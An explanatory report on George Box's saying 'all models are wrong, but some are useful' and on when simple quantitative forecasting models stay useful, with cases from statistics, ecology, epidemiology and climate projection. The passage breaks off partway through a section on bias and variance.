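# All models are wrong: when simple quantitative models of the future are still useful for decisions

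## What did George Box mean by "all models are wrong"?

"All models are wrong, but some are useful" is a remark by George E. P. Box (1919–2013), a British-born statistician who taught for decades at the University of Wisconsin. It concerns the gap between a real system and the equations used to describe it. Statistics teachers quote it to students, and forecasters quote it too, often when somebody points out what their equations leave out. Forecasters have a special difficulty because nobody can check a forecast of oil prices in twenty years, or of progress in artificial intelligence, before people have to act on it. Whether the remark helps them depends on Box's original argument, which was more demanding than the slogan.

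A model here is a simplified representation of a system, used to answer a question about it. It is a set of equations with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The equations and the choice of variables in them are the model's structure. Box's own example was the ideal gas law, PV = RT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a fixed amount of gas through a constant R. The law's structure is that pressure times volume rises in proportion to temperature, and its parameter is R, which experimenters had to measure. Under this law, halving the volume of the gas at the same temperature doubles its pressure.

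No real gas obeys this law exactly, because the law assumes that molecules take up no room and don't attract each other. Real molecules do both, so the error grows when the gas is dense or close to turning liquid. In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals corrected part of the error by adding two parameters, one for size and one for attraction, but his equation isn't exact either. Yet the simple law is close enough for air in a tyre. Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, pointed out that the law's structure is also informative because it comes from a physical account of how molecules move. He thought there was no need to ask whether such a model is true, since the answer is no if truth means the whole truth. He wanted people to ask whether the model is illuminating and useful.

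### How the remark came into print

Rick Wicklin, a statistician at the software company SAS, traced the saying's appearances in print for SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025). Box used the words "all models are wrong" twice in his 1976 article "Science and Statistics", each time as a reason for advice. He argued that scientists can't get a correct model by adding detail, so they should look for an economical description instead, and that they should stay alert to what is *importantly* wrong. The article doesn't include the words "but some are useful", but it does express the idea. Box observed that nature contains no normal distribution (the bell curve) and no straight line, yet a statistician who assumes both can often get results that match the real world well enough.

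The full sentence dates from a talk Box gave in April 1978, at a conference on robustness held by the US Army Research Office in North Carolina. Academic Press printed the talk in 1979, with the sentence as a section heading. Box used it again in 1987, in *Empirical Model-Building and Response Surfaces*, a textbook he wrote with Norman Draper. There, Box and Draper were using a polynomial (a quadratic curve, say) to approximate an unknown relation between inputs and an output, and they wrote that being an approximation need not make the polynomial less useful.

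The textbook also seems to be the source of a less famous version, in which the practical question about models is "how wrong do they have to be to not be useful". Wicklin checked page 424, where several websites had placed it, and found only the familiar sentence. The quotation site WIST places it on page 74, and the University of St Andrews reproduces the wording without a page number. This version is better for a forecaster because it asks about the degree of error, which can be judged once someone has specified what the model is for. The slogan applies to every model, so it can't help anyone choose between two of them.

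Others had the idea before Box, including the French poet Paul Valéry, who wrote decades earlier that what is simple is always false and what is not simple is unusable. Box contributed an argument about how to work with models even though they are wrong.

### The case for few parameters

Box called a model parsimonious when it has few parameters, and he gave three reasons for preferring such models. First, when the important part of the truth is simple, a complicated model obscures what a simple one would make clear. Second, a model with fewer parameters gives more precise fitted values, because their average variance grows in proportion to the number of parameters estimated from the same data. Third, once modelers start adding complexity for its own sake, they have no natural place to stop.

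Box illustrated that last point in a footnote. Suppose an analyst assumes that the errors in some data follow a bell curve. A critic objects that real errors include more extreme values than that, so the analyst adds a parameter for heavy tails. The critic says that the errors might also be lopsided, so the analyst adds another parameter. The critic then suggests that each error might depend on the one before it, or on the last two. When the analyst has dealt with all this, the critic can still question the form of the main equation, and then the choice of input variables.

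Some parameters are worth adding, so the model with the fewest isn't always the best. Box wanted modellers to elaborate "judiciously and grudgingly". In one set of textile data, changing the scale on which the analysts measured the output added one parameter, but it let them cut the others from ten to four and reduced the relative variance to a third.

Box advised modellers to work out what to put in a model by repeating a cycle. The modeller picks a tentative model from preliminary plots and existing knowledge of the subject, and analyses the data as if the model were right. Then the modeller switches from sponsor to critic and examines the residuals, the gaps between the model's values and the observed ones. A pattern in the residuals is evidence that the model lacks something, so the modeller alters the model and repeats the cycle. Box compared this with a chemist testing the filtrate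 after an extraction. When the residuals hold no more information, everything extractable is in the model. But he cautioned that patternless residuals don't rule out improvement, since they could depend on an input that nobody has thought of yet.

A case from finance shows what can go wrong when modelers skip the criticism. In 1969 Coen, Gomme and Kendall took 55 quarterly values of the Financial Times share index and fitted an equation that related them to British car production six quarters earlier and a commodity price index seven quarters earlier. Both inputs were very highly significant, and the three concluded that they had found leading indicators for share prices. They had assumed that the error in one quarter was unrelated to the error in the next. They could have seen the problem by plotting each residual against the following one. When Box and Paul Newbold dropped that assumption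 in 1971, the apparent effects vanished, and the current share price gave much better forecasts than the equation did.

The cycle works only if new data keep arriving. Someone who models share prices gets a new residual every quarter, but someone who forecasts a new event in 2045 may have nothing to check the model against until then. The people who rely most on Box's remark are often in the second position.

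### Errors that the checks do not reveal

Box did not fully trust residuals, even when he had data. He called it dangerous when a wrong model leads to a seriously misleading analysis and the usual checks are unlikely to reveal the problem.

Box's first example is bad observations. The standard model applies the same equation to every measurement, with no allowance for a misread dial or a mislabelled sample. Box put the chance of at least one bad value in a set of twenty at about 63% if one measurement in twenty is bad on average. If an analyst assumes there are none, the ordinary fitting methods choose the parameters that make the residuals look as much as possible like pure noise. This shifts the fit towards the bad values and makes them harder to detect from the residuals. His other example is Bartlett's test, a standard way to compare how variable several groups are. Departures from the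 bell curve that are too slight for a diagnostic check to detect can invalidate its result.

For hazards of this sort, Box advised modellers to use their knowledge of the field to build protection into the model from the start, and to check the residuals for the others. This takes a lot of judgement, because guarding against every hazard would be an endless task and a modeller has to choose which ones to worry about. Box had made this point in 1976, when he warned against worrying about mice when there are tigers abroad.

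By 1979 he had a rule for telling them apart, which he took from the study of measurement error. Suppose that an answer y depends on an assumption b, so that y = f(b). The analyst uses the conventional value b₀ when the right one is b. The answer is then off by roughly

(b − b₀) × f′(b₀).

The first factor is the size of the departure from the assumption. The second, which Box called the specific transmission, is the rate at which the answer changes as the assumption changes. A large departure can therefore do less harm than a tiny one if the answer is much less sensitive to it. Heavy tails, for example, badly distort the results of Bartlett's test but have comparatively little effect on the standard tests for comparing averages.

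An experiment with random numbers in the same chapter illustrates the point better than the formula. Statisticians had worked hard on tests that do not assume a bell curve, such as the Mann-Whitney test, as safer alternatives to the familiar t test. Box reported results for both tests on 1,000 pairs of samples, with ten observations in each sample, all from sources with the same average. A test at the 5% level should then raise about 50 false alarms, give or take about 7. The experiment covered three shapes of error (flat, bell-shaped and strongly lopsided), with and without correlation between successive errors. The table gives the lowest and highest numbers of false alarms across the three shapes.

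| Successive errors | False alarms, t test | False alarms, Mann-Whitney test | Either test, after randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 47–56 | 43–45 | 41–60 |
| Correlated, −0.4 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 43–63 |
| Correlated, +0.4 | 105–125 | 96–110 | 43–59 |

The shape of the error distribution, which had worried statisticians, hardly affected either test, but correlation between observations made both unreliable. Randomly allocating the observations to the two samples fixed the problem, and that precaution has nothing to do with the choice of test. Box concluded that the designers of such tests had to some extent misdirected their efforts.

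Box also considered whether the data contain evidence about the size of the departure. He used Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of plants, in which one plant of each pair was self-fertilised and the other cross-fertilised. Box's estimate of the average difference in height changed a good deal as he varied the assumed shape of the errors, but the shapes responsible for most of the change fitted the data poorly. When he weighted each shape by the evidence for it, the estimate was fairly near the ordinary one. An estimate that is sensitive to an assumption can therefore still be reliable. With a small sample, however, the weights have to come mostly from prior judgement, and Box remarked that this is so whether or not the analyst admits it.

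### Is the remark trivial, confused or an excuse?

David Cox, Box's co-author on the 1964 paper that contains the textile data, objected to the saying in a 1995 comment on *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference*, in which Chatfield (1995) wrote that many would regard a "true" model as a fiction. Cox replied that it does not help just to say that all models are wrong, because the word "model" already implies simplification and nobody sensible expects a few formulae to describe a complex biological or social system exactly. He argued that the task is to build idealised representations that capture the important, stable aspects of the system.

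J. Michael Steele, another statistician, used a city map to make a similar complaint. He argued that a map is wrong if it misnames a building or shows a one-way street running the wrong way, but not if it leaves out the trees. Andrew Gelman accepted Steele's point but still defended Box's remark as a way to keep a model's imperfections in mind.

Cox is surely right about the slogan on its own, but his complaint has much less force against Box's texts. Box thought it obvious that models are false, and spent his pages on what to do about it. He wrote that it would be very remarkable if a simple model fitted any real system exactly. He did less to develop the other half of the sentence, that some models are useful. The statistician Terry Speed agreed with that half in a column, but asked where we find out which ones are. Decades after Box, *On the uses and abuses of regression models* (2023)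 still reported few if any attempts to explain in depth how one might define a model's usefulness.

Another objection is that truth and falsity are the wrong terms for models. Thad Tarpey gave a talk in 2009 with a title that reverses Box's phrase, and its abstract appears in *All Models are Right, Most are Useless* (2012), a post on Gelman's blog. Tarpey described a model as a means of extracting information from data, and he promised examples of models that are correct but not true. An ecologist who commented on the post thought that Box's wording misleads students for a different reason, since models are often useful *because* they are wrong, in that they leave out minor factors to isolate the major ones.

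This is partly right, since a bare equation, like a hammer, isn't true or false. But people use equations to make claims. An engineer who uses PV = RT to choose the thickness of a tank is making a claim about the pressure in that tank, and the claim can be off by 1% or by 40%. "Wrong" can describe such claims, and it comes in degrees. Wasserman (2000), in *Bayesian Model Selection and Model Averaging*, observed that Newtonian physics and general relativity are both wrong and that it still makes sense to compare them. The degree can be hard to establish. *Models and Simulations in Material Science* (2013) cautions that modellers can measure how well a model matches a set of data but can never find exactly how far it is from the real system.

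*Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) argues that most models are correct, and that this is why they are useful. It reasons that a model in serious use has already been tested against data and criticised by other analysts, and that this process has made it largely true of the world, though never complete or final. The paper accepts Box's warning against endless elaboration and rejects only the idea that models are always wrong. Its argument is plausible for the gas law, which has been tested by two centuries of measurement. A model of an event that hasn't happened yet has had little such testing, so the argument gives forecasters little reassurance.

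Some critics say that people use the remark to excuse bad work. *Most aren't even useful*, a post on a personal blog, describes people using it as a retort when somebody points out a model's shortcomings, as if Box had given modellers "carte blanche to be wildly incorrect". Smith (2011) also warns of the hazard in his title, *All models are wrong, but some are dangerous*. The criticism accurately describes how people use the remark, but the 1976 article doesn't excuse bad work, since a modeller who cites it accepts a duty to look for what is importantly wrong.

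Some later writers have tried to define that duty. Andrea Saltelli and Silvio Funtowicz concluded in *When All Models Are Wrong*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that anyone who bases policy on a model must meet strict standards of transparency about it. David Hand argued in *Wonderful Examples, but Let's not Close Our Eyes* (2014) that a useful model has to be comprehensible to the people who will act on it. He recalled a manager at Citicorp whose business waited more than 20 months for a professor to deliver the "Cadillac" of credit-scoring systems when a "Chevrolet" would have done.

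### Parameters, structures and deep uncertainty

Box distinguished a model's equations from its numbers, and a modeller can be uncertain about either. Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right values of the numbers, taking the equations as given, as when R in the tank example is measured imprecisely. Structural uncertainty means not knowing whether the model has the right equations and variables, such as whether the gas in the tank is thin enough for PV = RT to hold.

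Analysts usually handle parameter uncertainty by Monte Carlo simulation, in which they run the model many times with parameters drawn at random from chosen ranges and look at the spread of the results. (Box's 1,000 pairs of samples came from the same technique, with random errors in place of random parameters.) For example, a quantity that doubles at a steady pace needs four doublings to reach sixteen times its present size. If the doubling time could be anything from four to eight months, with every value equally likely, a computer can estimate when the quantity will reach that size by drawing ten thousand doubling times, multiplying each by four and sorting the results. The median, or middle result, is about 24 months. A tenth of the results fall below about 17.6 months (the 10th percentile), and a tenth fall above about 30.4 months (the 90th percentile). A forecaster might report this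 as "24 months, with an 80% interval of 18 to 30".

All ten thousand of those runs have steady doubling built in. If growth is slowing, the true date may be later than any of them gives, and another million draws would not help. In *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995), David Draper (a different Draper from Box's co-author) complained that statisticians routinely allow for uncertainty about a model's parameters but less often for uncertainty about its structure. They commonly search the data for the single best structure and then proceed as if they knew it was correct. Chatfield thought uncertainty about the model was likely to be more serious than the other sources of uncertainty that statisticians had given far more attention.

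One response is to put probabilities on the structures as well. This requires listing the candidates and judging how likely each is, which economists have long doubted is always possible. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds or estimate them from a record of similar cases, from uncertainty, where no such record exists. An insurer knows roughly what share of houses burn down each year, but a manufacturer with an entirely new kind of product has no similar cases to count.

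In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, of the American research institute RAND, widened Knight's idea into what they called deep uncertainty. It exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities of its key variables and parameters, or the value of the possible outcomes. Unlike Knight's definition, theirs includes disagreement. Two governments that trust different models of the same river and value the farms and cities along it differently face deep uncertainty about a dam, even if each has a precise probability for every flood.

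## What can a false model be good for?

How accurate a model needs to be depends on what it is used for. Suppose a forecaster uses a computer model of storm surge, the rise in sea level a hurricane causes along a coast, to predict whether the water at a harbour will pass a hazardous level in the next 48 hours. If the hazardous level is two metres and the model predicts a rise of five, the forecaster's warning will be right even if the sea rises only four. An engineer who used the same prediction to design a sea wall would build it a metre too high.

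Philosophers of science call this standard adequacy for purpose. Wendy Parker gave a detailed account of it in 2020, with storm surge as one of her examples. On her account, a model is adequate for a type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve their purpose. An analyst may also happen to reach the right conclusion with a model once, but that is little reason to rely on it again.

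### A user, a question and a context

Under Parker's standard, whether a model is good enough depends on its users and the methods used with it, as well as on how well it matches the world. Very accurate equations can explain nothing to users who find them too complex to follow. A simplification may be harmless with one method of estimating the starting conditions but ruin the forecast with another, because it amplifies the errors in that method's estimates.

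One of her real cases is a Dutch study of the Rhine delta, whose researchers wanted to screen and rank water policies up to the end of this century. Their model had to be accurate enough about floods and droughts, but also fast, because they had five years to test many policies under several climates. A more faithful model that took a month per run would have been worse for this job. They also valued the model's transparency, because they planned to explore the options with the people affected.

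The older approach is to judge a model by how well it fits historical data, whatever its purpose. *What is an Adequate Model?* (Weil, 1983) describes how classical statistics treats a model as invalid if the correlation between its simulated values and the historical ones falls below some threshold. It contrasts this with decision theory, which starts from the value of the information to someone making a decision. Climate scientists have in effect adopted the second approach. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave some models in the latest international set less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but kept them for some other variables.

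People often can't tell whether a model is adequate for its purpose. A forecaster can test a storm-surge model on each new hurricane. Analysts can't wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to test a model of how radioactive material would spread, so they test it on other substances in other places, and a good result on flat ground is weak evidence about a reactor among hills. Parker (2024), in *Model Evaluation*, lists further obstacles, such as models too opaque for anyone to see why they give their results. The philosopher Joel Katzav concluded that climate scientists should give up on adequacy and ask only whether a model's results are real possibilities. Parker answered that showing what is possible is still a purpose, though an easier one to meet. A model may be adequate for showing that three degrees of warming could happen without being adequate for predicting the warming to within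 half a degree. Parker's answer seems right, but it doesn't help a planner who needs the more precise prediction.

Adequacy for purpose can also stop being a good test when one group produces the data and another uses them, as Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* with an example from research on microbes. A published forecast is in a similar position, because readers may use it in ways its makers never considered.

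### Why nobody can verify a model of an open system

Officials who have to defend a decision would prefer a certified model. In 1986 the US Department of Energy, which was studying Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a site for nuclear waste, defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Ecologists used the word in conflicting ways. Rykiel (1996) found that some thought validation was essential and others thought it was impossible.

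*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that numerical models of natural systems cannot be verified or validated. The argument depends on the difference between closed and open systems. A mathematical proof is closed because its premises contain everything that bears on the conclusion. The paper illustrates an open system with the promise "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." Suppose it rains, but a visitor finds the house empty because the writer's mother has died. The promise was sincere but incomplete. Finding the writer at home wouldn't prove that it is raining either, since the writer may have decided to work on a sunny day.

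A groundwater model is open in the same way. It needs a value for the permeability of the rock at every point, and nobody has measured more than a few. Drilling enough holes to measure the rest would change the rock. If the model's output disagrees with observed water levels, the modeller knows that something is wrong but often not what. Agreement is even harder to interpret, because different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel out.

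Modellers usually get a model to match the data by adjusting its parameters, which is called calibration. Some hydrologists reserved half of the data for a second step, which they called verification. But the model usually matched the reserved data poorly at first, so they adjusted the parameters again, and that half became part of the calibration. Oreskes and colleagues called the result "forced empirical adequacy". They also cited a review of five studies in which hydrologists checked the forecasts of old groundwater models against what had happened. None of the models had predicted accurately. The modellers had either misunderstood the system or failed to anticipate changes in it, and several had calibrated their models on records too short to show the range of natural conditions.

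The logical part of this argument rules out certainty about any general claim about nature, including the gas law, so it can't be used to decide which models to trust. The paper accepts that observations can confirm a model in part and by degrees. The five failures are more worrying because they concern how calibrated models perform, though five groundwater studies are a small sample.

Parker thought that even "confirming the model" was the wrong aim. If everybody knows that a model is false, no observation can make it true, but a good fit to the data can support the narrower claim that the model will do a particular job. The distinction matters because people who believe that data have confirmed the model in general will also trust outputs that its simplifications make worthless.

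### Generality, realism and precision

A modeller who can't have a completely true model has to choose which falsehoods to accept. The ecologist Richard Levins discussed this choice in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), which biologists and philosophers still argue over. He began with what he called the naive, brute-force approach, which tries to represent the system faithfully. Such a model of several evolving species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Computers couldn't solve the equations, and nobody would understand the solution if they could.

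Modellers therefore have to simplify, and Levins claimed that they can't maximise generality, realism and precision at once. Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured what mattered to one species over a short period and got precise predictions about it. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism. Their equations for predators and prey ignored time lags, and they hoped the omissions would do little harm. Levins preferred to give up precision. He might claim that an uncertain environment leads species to use a wider range of habitats, without saying how much wider.

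Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993. Plutynski (2006), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, quotes their definitions. One model is more general than another if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it takes account of more independent variables known to have an effect. A model is precise if it gives point predictions. With these definitions they could show that the three aims need not conflict. For example, take a population of size N that grows at a rate r without limit:

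dN/dt = rN.

Now add crowding, so that growth stops when the population reaches a ceiling K:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

The first equation is a special case of the second, with the effect of crowding set to zero, so the second is more realistic and at least as general. Orzack and Sober also worried that if scientists may choose which aims to pursue, as Levins held, each model would be judged only by its own standards and nobody could say which is best.

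Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that he had never denied that a modeller can improve all three at once, since anyone can do so by starting from a bad model. He claimed that good models eventually reach a boundary where a gain in one respect requires a loss in another. If extra terms always improved everything, he asked, why would anyone stop adding them? He also rejected measuring realism by the number of variables. A model in which plants need "nutrients" is realistic. Replacing "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium adds variables but makes the model less realistic, because it then implies that nitrogen and phosphorus don't matter.

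The philosopher Michael Weisberg defended Levins in 2006, and argued that the main aim of the 1966 paper was to justify the use of several idealised models side by side. On this reading the trade-off is a fact about people with limited time, data and understanding who study complicated things, and a formal counterexample doesn't refute it. (Levins also thought that a result shared by several different models was more reliable, which is a separate question about evidence.)

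Orzack and Sober were right that no theorem forbids a model from gaining generality, realism and precision at once, but forecasters seldom have that option. Orzack and Sober also worried that choosing among the three is a matter of taste. Judging a model by its adequacy for purpose answers that worry. Someone who sets next year's catch for one fishery needs precision and can do without generality, because a model that gives the wrong catch is inadequate for that purpose.

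### How deliberate falsehoods help

So far this report has treated a model's falsehoods as drawbacks. The philosopher William Wimsatt argued in "False Models as Means to Truer Theories" (1987) that they can also be useful. Scientists can learn from a model's failures if they can trace each one to a particular assumption, which is easier in a simple model with a known falsehood than in a complicated model with falsehoods throughout.

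A good example is the neutral model of evolution, which the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura published in 1968 and which Plutynski uses to defend Levins. Kimura assumed that some mutations have no effect at all on survival. In a population of N individuals with two copies of each gene, there are 2N copies. If each copy mutates at a rate u per generation, the population gains 2Nu new mutations per generation. None of them has an advantage, so each has the same chance as any other copy of eventually spreading to the whole population, which is 1/(2N). The rate at which neutral mutations take over is therefore

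2Nu × 1/(2N) = u.

Population size cancels out, so under these assumptions a large population and a small one accumulate neutral changes at the same rate. The assumptions are almost never exactly true, but biologists can use the model as a baseline and look for departures from it. In 1991 John McDonald and Martin Kreitman compared a gene in closely related species of fruit fly. They counted the mutations that alter the protein and those that don't, both between species and within each species. If all the mutations were neutral, the ratio of the two kinds should be the same in both comparisons. They found more protein-altering differences between species than the neutral model predicts. Because that model leaves out natural selection, they concluded from the excess that selection had favoured some of the changes.

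Climate scientists do something similar when they run a model without the rise in greenhouse gases. They know that this run is false, but they compare it with a run that includes the gases to see how much of the observed warming disappears.

Whether a false assumption is harmless can depend on the question. The founders of population genetics assumed that natural selection has a constant strength, though they knew that environments vary. They wanted to find out whether weak selection could produce evolutionary change. Levins pointed out that if an advantage varies between 0.1% and 1%, its effects lie between those of a constant 0.1% and a constant 1%, so including variation would have complicated the model without changing the answer. Later biologists asked what a varying environment does to a population, so the same assumption would have removed what they wanted to study.

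### Uses other than prediction

In "Why Model?" (2008), Joshua Epstein, who builds computer simulations of societies, complained that people tend to ask what a model predicts, and he listed sixteen other reasons to build one. He pointed out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes, although nobody can use it to say when the next one will come. He also argued that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already using a model, but it is in their head, where nobody can inspect its assumptions or check that they are consistent. Four of the uses matter most to forecasters, and each requires the model to be right about something different.

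Two false models can bound an answer if the truth lies between them. For example, geneticists infer the distance between two genes on a chromosome from how often the genes are separated when paired chromosomes swap segments, which happens as egg and sperm cells form. A second swap between the same two genes undoes the first. Let d be the average number of swaps between them. If one swap prevented any other nearby, the genes would end up apart in a share d of cells. If swaps were independent of each other, the share would be ½(1 − e^(−2d)), as J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1919. For d = 0.3, the two formulas give 30% and about 23%. In most chromosomes, one swap makes another nearby less likely but not impossible, so the true share is usually in between. The modeller can use these bounds without a correct account of the swaps, but has to know that the two assumptions err in opposite directions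 and that the answer moves steadily from one bound to the other as swaps become more independent.

Modellers can also use sensitivity analysis to find out which assumptions matter, by changing them one at a time or several together and seeing how far the output moves. In the earlier example, a quantity needs four more doublings at about six months each. An error of one month in the doubling time moves the date by four months, while an error of one in the number of doublings moves it by six. An analyst who is equally unsure about both should work on the number of doublings first. For this use, the model has to be roughly right about how strongly each input affects the output. Modellers can't use this method to discover that a variable missing from the model matters.

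Exposing reasoning to criticism requires less accuracy than any of the other uses. Levins gave the example of a theorem that a population with a higher natural growth rate r will be smaller on average. This follows from the equation above if the ceiling K varies over time. Writing out the reasoning let him see that a high r speeds up growth when the population is below the ceiling but also speeds up the crash when it is above, which nobody had intended when they defined r. He added one term for outside predators and found that the result could reverse, so he declined to treat it as a biological fact. For this use, the model had to state the argument honestly, and readers had to be able to examine its parts. A model hides the reasoning if the modeller chooses the answer first and then adjusts the equations to produce it. Oreskes and colleagues advised scientists to be suspicious when asked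 to use a model to validate a predetermined result.

To compare policies, a planner needs the difference between them more than the level of either. Suppose a model puts flood damage at 130 million euros with the present dikes and 104 million with higher ones, and both figures are 30% too high. The true figures are 100 and 80, and the higher dikes still come out ahead. An error that affects only one of the policies is much worse. If people build more houses behind the higher dikes because they feel safe, and the model leaves this out, its ranking may be backwards. A model that ranks policies correctly can still mislead someone who has to weigh the saving against the cost of construction, because the saving is 20 million and not 26 million. (How to choose a policy when nobody trusts the model fully is a separate problem.)

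### Projection and prediction

Comparing policies usually means asking what would happen under each, though at most one will be adopted. Modellers therefore distinguish projections from predictions. A prediction is unconditional, as in "the town will flood this winter". A projection is conditional, as in "if nobody repairs the dike, the town will flood this winter". If somebody repairs the dike and the town stays dry, the prediction was wrong but the projection may have been right. Turning a projection into a prediction requires judging how likely its conditions are.

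#### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and his colleagues at Imperial College London published their ninth report on COVID-19. They had adapted an influenza simulation that tracks individuals at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. In the main version, they assumed each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and about 0.9% of those infected would die. The table gives the number of simulated deaths under different conditions.

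| Condition | Deaths, Great Britain | Deaths, United States | Did the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control measures and no spontaneous change in behaviour | about 510,000 | about 2.2 million | No |
| Isolation of cases, quarantine of their households, distancing by older people | about 250,000 | 1.1–1.2 million | No |
| Isolation, household quarantine, distancing by everyone and closed schools, switched on and off for two years | thousands to tens of thousands | no comparable figure | Only roughly, and with different timing |

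The largest British figure can be roughly estimated without a simulation. The team expected 81% of the population to catch the virus if nobody did anything. That is about 53 million of Great Britain's 65 million people, and if 0.9% of them died, there would be about 475,000 deaths. The simulation mattered much more for the other rows, which depend on who meets whom.

Ferguson's team described the first condition as unlikely. News reports often left it out and said the scientists expected half a million deaths in Britain, or 2.2 million in the United States. The British government ordered a lockdown on 23 March. Two days later, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000. Some American commentators said he had retracted his forecast. He replied that his assessment had not changed, since the two figures were for different policies.

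He was right about that, but the lower figure was close to an ordinary prediction, because the lockdown it assumed was already in force. That prediction was too low, as the United Kingdom had recorded more than 40,000 deaths by that summer.

Nobody can check the figure of 510,000 in the same way, because it was conditional on governments not acting, and the report helped persuade them to act. People can still check some of the model's inputs. An antibody survey of 100,000 adults in England later put the death rate among infected people at about 0.9%, as the team had assumed. But Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, reran the Imperial simulation and found that it would have forecast the first wave well if each case had infected about 3.5 others instead of 2.4. This is mildly encouraging about the model's structure, but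 they chose 3.5 after seeing the deaths, so the good fit is a calibration and not a test.

The condition about spontaneous behaviour mattered a great deal. In April 2020, *Intervention strategies against COVID-19 and their estimated impact on Swedish healthcare capacity* (Gardner et al.) applied a similar simulation to Sweden, which had no lockdown, and estimated about 96,000 deaths if the government kept to its policy. The government broadly did, and Sweden had recorded fewer than 6,000 deaths by the end of July. Swedes had cut their contacts and travel a good deal without being ordered to. The Swedish model was not Imperial's, and its failure may have had other causes too, but it is a reason to read the 510,000 as something like an upper bound rather than the number who would have died in Britain without a lockdown. This may not have mattered much for the choice in March 2020, because even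 an epidemic with half as many deaths would have overwhelmed the hospitals.

#### Fifty years of climate projections

Climate models have had a fairer test, because enough time has passed and modellers published their assumptions as numbers. A climate model's inputs include future amounts of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate, which depend on what people do. The projected warming can therefore be wrong because the modeller misunderstood the climate or guessed wrong about emissions.

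*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global average temperature, from models published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures that followed. On a simple comparison of warming over time, 10 of the 17 were consistent with the observations.

They then corrected for errors in the projected emissions by dividing the warming by the change in forcing, for each model and for the real world, and comparing the two ratios. Forcing is the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses, in watts per square metre. Suppose a modeller projected 0.9°C of warming from an extra 1.8 watts, while the world warmed by 0.6°C with an extra 1.2 watts. The projection was 50% too high, but both ratios are 0.5°C per watt, so the error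 came from the forcing the modeller assumed and not from how the model responded to it. After this correction, 14 of the 17 were consistent with the observations.

The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA published in 1988. Their middle scenario projected considerably faster warming than occurred, largely because they assumed higher emissions of methane and chlorofluorocarbons than there turned out to be. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut chlorofluorocarbons by about half to protect the ozone layer, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. With the actual forcing, the model's warming was in line with the observed warming.

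The relevant count depends on the user. Someone who wants to know whether the models had the physics right needs the 14. A city that planned its drainage in 1990 around a single projected temperature would have cared about the 10, because it had to live with the actual climate. Scientists know the actual forcing less precisely than the actual temperature, so the corrected comparison has wider margins of error and is easier to pass. The test also covers only the global average, so it doesn't show whether the models can predict rainfall in a particular region.

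### "It was only a projection"

The distinction between projection and prediction is sound, but it also gives authors an excuse. If a projection fails, its author can say that the conditions didn't hold, and in an open system at least one condition will nearly always be unmet. If the author can always make this defence, no outcome can count against the claim. Readers still treat the number as a forecast, so the author gets the attention that a forecast attracts without the risk of being wrong.

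The climate test suggests how to answer this. Blaming the error on emissions was acceptable because other people could check that explanation. Hansen's group had published the amounts of each gas in its scenarios, so others could later replace them with measured values and see whether the error went away. For three of the 17 projections, it remained.

Report 9 also stated its conditions in advance, but one of them, "no spontaneous change in behaviour", was much harder to check. It had no unit, and Report 9 did not say how much behaviour would have to change before the figure stopped applying. The team could have added a version in which people cut their contacts by, say, a third as deaths rose. Phone companies' movement records would then have shown within weeks which version was closer to what people were doing.

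Stating the conditions of a forecast also helps when the event is distant, because forecasters can often check the conditions long before the outcome. A climate modeller in 1988 had to wait decades to check the predicted warming, but could check the assumed emissions against actual emissions every year.

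## When do simple models forecast better than complex ones?

A simple model forecasts better than a complex one when leaving out detail causes less error than estimating the parameters for that detail would. Extra detail can bring a model closer to the real system, but the modeller has to estimate the added parameters from data, and every estimate contains some error.

### Bias, variance and noise

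Suppose an output y depends on an input x through a true relation f, plus random noise that averages zero and has variance σ² (the average squared size of the noise):

y = f(x) + noise.

The modeller doesn't know f, but fits a model to n past observations and uses it to make a prediction g(x). A different set of past observations would have led to a slightly different prediction. Let m(x) be the average prediction over all the sets that could have arisen. The error on a new observation is then

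y − g(x) = [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − g(x)] + noise.

The bracket f(x) − m(x) is the bias, a systematic miss that comes from the form of the model. The bracket m(x) − g(x) is the accidental error from having seen one particular sample, and its average square is the model's variance. To get the expected squared error, square the whole sum and average it. The cross-products average to zero, because the accidental error is zero on average and the noise in a new observation is unrelated to the old data. What remains is

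expected squared error = bias² + variance + σ².

No model can reduce σ². Adding parameters usually lowers the bias and raises the variance.

Box gave the size of the variance in an appendix to his 1979 chapter. Take a model that is linear in its p parameters, and fit it by least squares, which means choosing the parameters that minimise the sum of the squared residuals. If the errors are independent and equally variable, the variance of the fitted values, averaged over the n data points, is

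pσ²/n.

If a model has one parameter and predicts the average of all n observations everywhere, the variance of its predictions is only σ²/n. If it has n parameters, its curve passes through every observation and the variance is σ², the same as for the raw data. Box pointed out that a model with n parameters doesn't summarise anything.

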